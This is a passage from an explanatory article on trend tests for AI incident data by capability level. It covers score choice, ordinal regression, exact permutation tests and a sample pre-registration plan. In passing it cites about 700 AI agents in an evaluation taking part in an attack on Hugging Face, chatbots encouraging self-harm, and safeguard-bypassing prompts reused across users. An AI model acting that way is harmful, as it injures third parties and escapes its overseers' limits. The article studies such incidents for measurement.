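If the levels correspond to a measured quantity, the evaluator can base the scorings on it. In 1985, John Tukey, Joseph Ciminera and Joseph Heyse proposed a test for drug trials that uses three scales: the dose itself, its logarithm and its rank. The test statistic is the largest of the three results, and the p-value is again corrected. For the hypothetical levels with average task lengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 10 hours, the z values are 2.20, 2.06 and 1.91, and the corrected two-sided p-value is about 0.04. The correction is smaller than in the genetic version because these three scorings are more alike. However, the result also depends on task length being a good guide to risk.

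### Order-based tests and their hidden scores

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test does not require user-assigned scores. It compares every pair of groups with a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in the other, and adds up the results (Chuang-Stein and Agresti, 1997, *A Review of Tests for Detecting a Monotone Dose-Response Relationship*).

The evaluator pairs each deployment at a higher level with each deployment at a lower one. A pair counts for the trend if only the higher-level deployment had an incident, and against it if only the lower-level one did. With 7, 7 and 15 incidents at levels 1, 2 and 3, comparing levels 1 and 2 gives 651 pairs for the trend and 651 against, which cancel out. Comparing levels 1 and 3 gives 1,395 pairs for the trend and 595 against, a net of 800 for it, and comparing levels 2 and 3 gives the same result. The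 net total is 800 + 800 = 1,600 pairs in favour of a trend.

The total can also be written as a sum over levels, in which the number of incidents at each level is multiplied by

number of deployments at lower levels − number of deployments at higher levels.

These multipliers are scores with the same spacing as average ranks. With three equal groups they are −200, 0 and 200, so the test gives the same result as equal steps (z = 1.91). With groups of 45, 50 and 5, the implied t is 0.63. In the study of drinking in pregnancy, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test would give a p-value of about 0.55, as average ranks did, and miss the possible association at high doses. For incident data, a test that uses only the order of the levels can still space them very unevenly.

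The same applies when severity is the outcome. In the two-year example where the direction depended on the weights, pairing every incident from one year with every incident from the other gives 10,000 pairs. The later incident is more severe in 2,800 pairs and less severe in 3,550, so the rank test finds a slight fall in severity (z = −1.0). It finds a fall because it implicitly gives the middle level a weight of 0.62, well above the 0.4 at which the trend changes direction. Maintainers of a tracker who consider catastrophic incidents much worse than the rest would disagree with this weight, but the test's output does not report it.

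Software menus can make it hard to tell which trend tests use scores. TStat's *Nonparametric tests for trend* lists four trend tests in the statistics program Stata. Three of them use scores for the groups, including one that also ranks the outcomes.

All these methods agree on many data sets. Chuang-Stein and Agresti analyse a trial in which 802 trauma patients received a placebo or one of three doses of a drug, and doctors recorded one of five outcomes from death to good recovery. Equally spaced scores and the Jonckheere–Terpstra test both give z = 3.10, and average ranks give 3.07. Outcome scores of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 10, which put most of the weight on a good recovery, lower z to 2.35, which is still significant. Chuang-Stein and Agresti recommend choosing scores that reflect the perceived distances between categories and, if in doubt, comparing the results from two or three sensible sets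 of scores.

### Ordinal regression for severity

An analyst who wants to model severity without choosing weights can use ordinal regression. It assumes that each incident has an unobserved, continuous severity and that boundaries divide this into the recorded levels. The most common version, the proportional odds model, is

log( P(Y ≤ j) / P(Y > j) ) = αⱼ − βx

where

- Y is the severity level of an incident;
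- x is the explanatory variable, such as the year;
- αⱼ is the boundary above level j on the unobserved scale;
- β is the effect of x, which is positive if severity rises.

Each extra unit of x multiplies the odds of being above any given boundary by e^β. The analyst doesn't have to assume evenly spaced boundaries, because the model estimates them from the data. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) illustrates this with a normal distribution. If 10 per cent of ratings are at the lowest level, the first boundary is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and if another 15 per cent are at the next level, the second boundary is 0.67 below the mean.

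The boundaries therefore show how common each level is under the assumed distribution, not how much worse one harm is than another. If a database started to record twice as many minor incidents, the estimated boundaries would move even if nobody had changed their view of how severe each harm is.

Suppose a tracker records 40, 50 and 10 incidents at levels 1, 2 and 3 in one year, and 30, 50 and 20 in the next. The odds of an incident being at level 2 or above rise by a factor of 1.56, and the odds of it being at level 3 rise by a factor of 2.25. The model combines these into one estimate of about 1.7. If the second year had 55, 25 and 20 incidents instead, the factors would be 0.55 and 2.25, and the combined estimate would be about 0.76. An analyst who saw only that estimate could conclude that there had been a modest improvement and miss that level 3 incidents had doubled. Analysts should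 therefore calculate the odds ratio at each boundary before relying on the combined one.

Syiem and Velloso argue that researchers in human–computer interaction should use ordinal regression much more often. In a sample of 94 papers from 2024, they found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data assumed that the distances between levels are meaningful. Of these, 154 were tests that researchers often consider safe for ordinal data, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired samples, which subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

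They also describe ordinal regression as more powerful than non-parametric tests. The gain should be negligible for a simple comparison of two years. Chuang-Stein and Agresti point out that one standard test of β in the proportional odds model is equivalent to a trend test with average ranks as severity scores. The model's main benefits are that it estimates the effect and can account for other variables, such as the type of AI system.

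### Monotonic effects for levels as doses

Bürkner and Charpentier (2020), in *Modelling monotonic effects of ordinal predictors in Bayesian regression models*, developed a method for levels that explain an outcome. It estimates the spacing and the effect together. If an analyst numbers the levels from 0 to D, the prediction for level x is

η = b₀ + b × D × (ζ₁ + … + ζₓ)

where

- η is the predicted outcome, or a transformation of it such as the log odds of an incident;
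- b₀ is the prediction for the lowest level;
- b is the average change per level, which can be positive or negative;
- ζᵢ is the share of the total change that occurs at step i. These shares are never negative and add up to 1.

All the steps go in the same direction, but their sizes can differ. With three levels, ζ₁ is the middle position t.

The method is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the step sizes, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Bürkner and Charpentier use a Dirichlet distribution, with one positive number αᵢ for each step. The expected share of step i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means more certainty. By default every α is 1, which makes all possible spacings equally likely. With five levels, and therefore four steps, this gives each step an expected share of 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 19 percentage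 points. Raising every α to 5 lowers the standard deviation to 9 points. An analyst who expects the first step to be three times as large as each of the others could use 9, 3, 3 and 3.

For three AI levels, the default prior makes t equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An evaluator whose anchors suggest a value between 0.1 and 0.4 could instead use α values of 3 and 9, which give t a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. This prior uses the anchors without treating them as exact.

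With the default prior for t and a flat prior for b, a rough calculation for 7, 7 and 15 incidents gives an average t of 0.36 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.91, so the 29 incidents provide very little information about the spacing. The probability that incidents rise with the level, averaged over all values of t, is about 97 per cent. This probability answers the evaluator's question more directly than a range of p-values, but it depends on both priors and would be lower with a prior that favoured small effects.

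The method is available in brms, a package for the statistics program R. In Bürkner and Charpentier's simulations, it predicted as well as or better than other methods for ordinal predictors when the true relationship went in one direction. But the model can't represent a peak at the middle level, so an evaluator should compare its fit with that of a model that gives each level its own incident rate. It also treats the levels as exact, so it doesn't correct for differences in capability among systems at the same level.

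### A significant trend does not mean a rise at every step

The epidemiologists Malcolm Maclure and Sander Greenland warned in 1992 that researchers often misread trend tests. A significant result is evidence against the rate being the same at every level, but it does not show that the rate rises from each level to the next. When the levels in the example are scored by task length in hours, the trend is significant (p = 0.028), even though levels 1 and 2 have the same number of incidents.

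Tests designed for increasing patterns can also give a significant result when the outcome does not improve at every step. Chuang-Stein and Agresti construct an example of a trial with 123 patients in which the average outcome is 2.72 on placebo, 2.62 on a low dose and 3.05 on a high dose. A version of Bartholomew's test for averages gives a p-value just below 0.05, even though patients on the low dose did worse than those on placebo. The high-dose average is high enough that these results would be unlikely if the drug had no effect.

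For a developer deciding where to introduce stricter safeguards, the changes in incident rate between adjacent levels matter more than the overall trend. An evaluator can report the incident rate at each level and the change from the level below, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Level | Deployments with an incident | Incident rate | 95% interval | Change from the level below | 95% interval |
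|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 100 | 7% | 3.4–13.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 7 of 100 | 7% | 3.4–13.7% | 0 points | −7.1 to 7.1 points |
| 3 | 15 of 100 | 15% | 9.3–23.3% | 8 points | −0.6 to 16.6 points |

None of these figures uses a score. The data are compatible with a rise of up to seven percentage points between levels 1 and 2, and with anything from almost no rise to a very large one between levels 2 and 3. Claiming a rise at every step would require both intervals for the change to lie above zero, and neither does. These intervals are a better guide than whether the intervals for the rates overlap, because two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly.

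## Setting the spacing before the incidents are analysed

An evaluator who has already seen the incidents can usually find a good reason for whichever levels, scores and test give the most interesting result. Writing these choices down beforehand removes that freedom. The evaluator can do so in seven steps:

1. State the question and the dose. Without a dose, there is no way to judge whether one spacing is more plausible than another.
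2. Freeze the level definitions and assign every system to a level without looking at its incidents. Otherwise a bad record may push a system to a higher level and create the trend that the test is supposed to look for.
3. Choose the unit of analysis and the denominator. They determine how much independent evidence the data contain and what an incident rate means.
4. Fix one primary scoring and a plausible range for the middle position, t. A single primary scoring protects the false-positive rate, and the range shows how much the result depends on that scoring.
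5. Name the test, since trend tests differ in their assumptions and some have hidden scores.
6. Set a rule for interpreting results that differ within the range, before knowing which interpretation would be convenient.
7. Publish the plan with a date, so that readers can check that it came first.

### The question and the levels

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a question template: how many harmful events occur in a given period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm? In their main example, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

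To compare levels, an evaluator assigns each one a dose, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The evaluator can then test, for example, whether the share of harmful conversations rises with task length. Assigning doses also helps to rule out unsuitable labels, such as levels that describe a model's safeguards.

A question can be too narrow for the available records. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenage suicides assisted by a language model, for which a search would find few full matches but many partial ones, such as cases involving adults. An evaluator can test the question's wording on older incidents that the analysis will not use.

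Assigning levels blind is difficult because people who know enough to classify AI models have often read about the models' failures. One solution is to assign the levels before the incident period begins, using only test results published by then. If the incidents have already happened, the evaluator can remove the models' names from the test results and ask someone else to assign the levels, although an expert may still recognise some of the models. The person who decides which reports count as incidents should not see the levels.

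### One attack or 700 incidents

METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 AI agents took part in a single attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and they exchanged messages with each other.

Suppose an incident tracker has ten incidents at each of three levels, with equal use at every level, and the attack is one of the ten at the top. The trend test then gives z = 0. If the tracker counts each agent in the attack as a separate incident, the top level has 709 incidents and z is about 32.

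The effect on a trend depends on when the series ends. If the tracker otherwise records ten incidents a month, counting the July attack as 700 gives a rise of about 100 incidents a month from February to July. If the series continues to December, July is in the middle and the slope is zero.

Counting the attack as one incident is better for a trend test because the 700 agents are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about whether incidents rise with capability. The tracker can record the number of agents separately as a measure of the attack's size.

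Incidents involving the same model are often related, even when they occur months apart. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a prompt that bypasses its safeguards for one user will probably work for others. The developer may also fix a fault for everyone at once, and journalists who have covered one failure may look for more. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists two unresolved questions: whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments. An evaluator can't wait for a standard answer, so the plan should include a rule for counting related incidents.

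### Incidents per model, per month and per hour of use

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The next table gives an invented example with 12 models.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Months since release, each model | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Use, in millions of hours | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Incidents | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Incidents per model | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Incidents per model per month | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
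| Incidents per million hours of use | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

From the bottom level to the top, incidents per month of deployment rise ninefold, while incidents per hour of use fall by two-thirds. The monthly rate is relevant to a regulator estimating how many incidents to expect after another release, and the hourly rate to a company choosing a model for a fixed amount of work.

Release dates are normally public, so anyone can count models and months. Use is much harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. They had to combine ChatGPT's published number of weekly users with estimates of web traffic to its competitors. Such figures cover whole products, and a product may run several models at different levels.

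Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much the measure matters in real data. They searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, then estimated the true numbers.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 |
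| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The jump to more than 10,000 harms comes almost entirely from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. But the estimated share of harmful conversations fell by nearly half.

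The fall in harm per conversation is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. They inferred these shares from OpenAI's tests of its own models and applied them to every chatbot. After allowing for rough margins of error in all their estimates, they estimated a 59 per cent probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10 per cent probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, at least one change was too small to classify.

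### Differences in definition and reporting delay

The evaluator also has to choose a source of incidents, and incident definitions differ between sources. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If safeguards at the top level stop an attack at the last moment, the attack could count under the first definition but not the second. The same events could therefore produce a rising trend in one source and a flat one in the other.

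Laws that require incident reporting will not solve this problem soon. The EU AI Act covers only serious incidents, and California's law covers only critical ones at a few large developers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires authorities to publish the reports.

Reporting delays mostly affect new models, which tend to be at the top level. Suppose incidents occur at the same monthly rate in every model but take four months to appear in a database. A model released 24 months ago then has 20 months of incidents on record, or 83 per cent of the total. One released six months ago has only two months, or 33 per cent. An evaluator who divided recorded incidents by months since release would calculate a rate 60 per cent lower for the newer model.

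To avoid this, the evaluator can end the incident period at least four months before downloading the data, and count deployment only up to the end of that period. This requires the date each incident happened. The European Commission's reporting template includes an incident's start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them, so the evaluator should state in the plan which date is used.

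Reporting deadlines can also affect severity trends. The EU AI Act allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. If companies took all the time allowed, the latest two weeks of data would contain too few of the incidents with the longest deadline. This matters for a weekly series but hardly at all for a yearly one.

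### The primary scoring and the range

The advice to choose scores in advance dates from the test's introduction. In *Some Methods for Strengthening the Common χ² Tests*, Cochran (1954) wrote that any set of scores gives a valid test if the analyst chooses the scores without consulting the results. He added that poor scores make the test less sensitive, so the analyst should base them on the best available understanding of the classification.

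Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 before seeing any incidents meets Cochran's condition for validity, but it doesn't follow his advice about sensitivity if there is evidence that the steps are unequal. In the example with 7, 7 and 15 incidents, t was 0.11 when task length was measured in hours and 0.37 when it was measured on a log scale. An evaluator who expected risk to rise with the logarithm of task length could choose 0.37 as the primary value and 0.11 to 0.37 as the plausible range.

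The plan should give the actual scores, because software may otherwise assign its own. SAS's *Cochran-Armitage Test for Trend* explains that when levels are words, the program uses their row numbers as scores by default. If the rows are in alphabetical order (High, Low, Medium), the top level gets the lowest score. With 7, 7 and 15 incidents at the low, medium and high levels, that would change z from 1.91 to −1.91. SAS's *Scores* lists three alternatives to the default: ranks and two versions of ridits, which are ranks rescaled by the number of cases.

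An evaluator might prefer to avoid choosing a spacing by merging the upper two levels. *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) compared scoring with merging in simulations where the explanatory variable and the outcome each had three levels. Tests with imperfect scores usually did about as well as tests on merged levels, or better. In one scenario, the right scores gave a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting the association, and four other scorings gave between 91 and 99 per cent. When the test also had to allow for strong hidden bias, the chance was 72 per cent with the right scores and between 37 and 71 per cent with the others. The choice of scores may therefore matter more for AI incidents than in a controlled experiment, because differences in safeguards and users are a likely source of bias.

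### An exact test for 12 models

If incidents from one model are related, the number of models limits the evidence more than the number of incidents does. With 12 models split 6, 4 and 2 across three levels, there are

12! / (6! × 4! × 2!) = 13,860

ways to assign them to the levels. A computer can go through every assignment, so the test needs neither random shuffling nor a normal approximation. It works as follows:

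1. Multiply each model's incident measure by the score of its level, and add up the results.
2. Repeat this for all 13,860 assignments, keeping each model's incidents with that model.
3. The one-sided p-value is the share of assignments whose total is at least as large as the observed one.

*Robust Methods for Disease-Genotype Association in Genetic Association Studies* (2013) uses exact enumeration instead of approximations for genetic studies with three ordered groups. *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014) shows that most standard trend statistics, including Cochran–Armitage, are equivalent under permutation. The choice of scores and units to shuffle in the plan therefore matters more than the choice among these statistics.

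Suppose both models at the top level and one at the bottom had a serious incident, and the other nine models did not. The table shows the assignments with the highest totals under two sets of scores.

| Levels of the three models with an incident | Assignments | Total with scores 0, 1, 2 | Total with scores 0, 0.9, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One middle, two top | 252 | 5 | 4.9 |
| One bottom, two top (observed) | 378 | 4 | 4 |
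| Two middle, one top | 756 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Any other | 12,474 | 3 or less | 2.9 or less |

With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the observed result ties with the one in the third row, so both count towards the p-value, which is (252 + 378 + 756) / 13,860, or 0.10. Lowering the middle score to 0.9 breaks the tie and reduces the p-value to 630 / 13,860, or 0.045.

The exact test assumes that models are interchangeable if incidents are unrelated to level. This is doubtful when several models are versions of one another and share faults. The evaluator could shuffle whole model families instead, but six families split 3, 2 and 1 across three levels have only 60 possible assignments, so the one-sided p-value could not fall below about 0.017.

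### The dispute over integer scores

Ivanova and Berger (2001), in *Drawbacks to Integer Scoring for Ordered Categorical Data*, objected to whole-number scores in exact tests because other scores could give more power. In the example, an evaluator who uses a 5 per cent threshold and scores the levels 0, 1 and 2 would reject a true null hypothesis only 1.8 per cent of the time. Changing the middle score to 0.9 raises that rate to 4.5 per cent, closer to the 5 per cent the evaluator was willing to accept, and the test also detects more real trends.

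Senn (2007), in *Drawbacks to noninteger scoring for ordered categorical data*, accepted that noninteger scores improve power but concluded that they are usually inferior to the simpler integer ones. Berger published a reply the same year. The dispute left open which of the many possible noninteger scores an analyst should use. Neuhäuser (2009) raised this question in *A Maximum Test for the Analysis of Ordered Categorical Data* and proposed a maximum test over several competing sets of scores, like the one for genetic data.

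If the evaluator in the example raises the middle score to 1.1 instead of lowering it to 0.9, the result in the third row moves ahead of the observed one. The p-value stays at 0.10, and the false-positive rate stays at 1.8 per cent. If the change is only meant to break ties, nothing about the levels favours 0.9 over 1.1, so an evaluator who had seen the incidents could pick whichever score gave the result they wanted.

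An evaluator whose anchor gives t = 0.37 has a better reason to use noninteger scores, because the choice is based on evidence about the levels, although these scores also give a p-value of 0.045. Where the evidence favours equal steps, accepting the ties or collecting more detail about each model, such as its incident rate, is better than adding an arbitrary decimal.

### Reading the result for 7, 7 and 15 incidents

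When scorings in the range give different results, a simple rule is to judge significance by the primary scoring alone and use the range only to qualify any claim of a trend. A significant result elsewhere in the range can't override a non-significant primary result, so the extra calculations add no false positives. With three levels and a positive z, the lowest z in any range of t is always at one end, so checking both ends is enough.

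Suppose the evaluator had fixed the plausible range of t at 0.11 to 0.37 in advance. For 7, 7 and 15 incidents, z runs from 2.06 to 2.20 and the two-sided p-value from 0.039 to 0.028. The trend is significant throughout that range, so anyone who rejects the finding because of the spacing would have to argue that t is above about 0.46.

These figures treat the 300 deployments as independent. Suppose they involve 12 models, four at each level, with 25 deployments each. At each of the two lower levels, the four models had 2, 2, 2 and 1 deployments with an incident. The table compares two ways in which the 15 deployments with an incident at the top level could be distributed among the four models there. The p-values are one-sided, and each range covers the planned values of t.

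| Deployments with an incident, by top-level model | p-value if deployments are independent | p-value from shuffling whole models |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.002 |
| 12, 1, 1, 1 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.33 |

In the first case, every top-level model had more incidents than any model at the lower levels, which would rarely happen by chance. In the second, almost the whole trend comes from one model. If level and incidents were unrelated, that model would have had a one in three chance of being at the top level, which is why the p-value is about a third. Without it, 3 of 75 deployments at the top level had an incident, or 4 per cent, which is lower than the 7 per cent at the other levels.

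The model with 12 incidents may still be dangerous, and its developer should investigate it. But the data would not show that more capable models have more incidents. No choice of spacing could fix this, so an evaluator should check how incidents are distributed among models before spending much time choosing t.

### A specimen plan

A plan for this example could be as short as the following, if the evaluator attached the level definitions and the test results.

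1. The question is whether the share of deployments with at least one damaging unauthorised action in 2027 rises with the capability of the model. The dose is the length of the tasks that the model can complete.
2. Two people will assign the 12 models to levels under the attached definitions, using only test results published before 1 December 2026. They will not consult incident records, and the levels will not change afterwards.
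3. The unit of analysis is a deployment, meaning one customer's use of one model throughout the year. Several incidents in one deployment count once. The denominator is the number of deployments at each level, and the report will also give hours of use if the developers supply them.
4. The primary scores are 0, 0.37 and 1, from the logarithm of task length. The plausible range for the middle score is 0.11 to 0.37, where 0.11 comes from task length in hours.
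5. The test is an exact permutation test that shuffles whole models. It is one-sided with a threshold of 2.5 per cent, which is as strict about increases as a two-sided test at 5 per cent.
6. If the primary result is significant, the report will claim a trend and state whether it holds at both ends of the range. If not, the report will claim no trend, whatever the other scores give. It will also show the result without the model that had the most incidents.
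7. The evaluator will publish this plan on 15 December 2026 and download the incident data on 30 April 2028. The analysis will include incidents that began in 2027, and the report will list every departure from the plan.

If the incidents at the top level were spread evenly across models, the report could say: "Incidents occurred in 7, 7 and 15 of 100 deployments at the lowest, middle and top levels. The rise with capability is significant under the planned scores (one-sided p = 0.002) and at both ends of the planned range, but not if the middle level is as capable as the top one (p = 0.12)."

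If one model accounted for most of the incidents at the top level, the sentence would instead read: "Incidents occurred in 7, 7 and 15 of 100 deployments at the three levels, but 12 of the 15 at the top level involved one model, and we found no significant trend across models (one-sided p = 0.33)."
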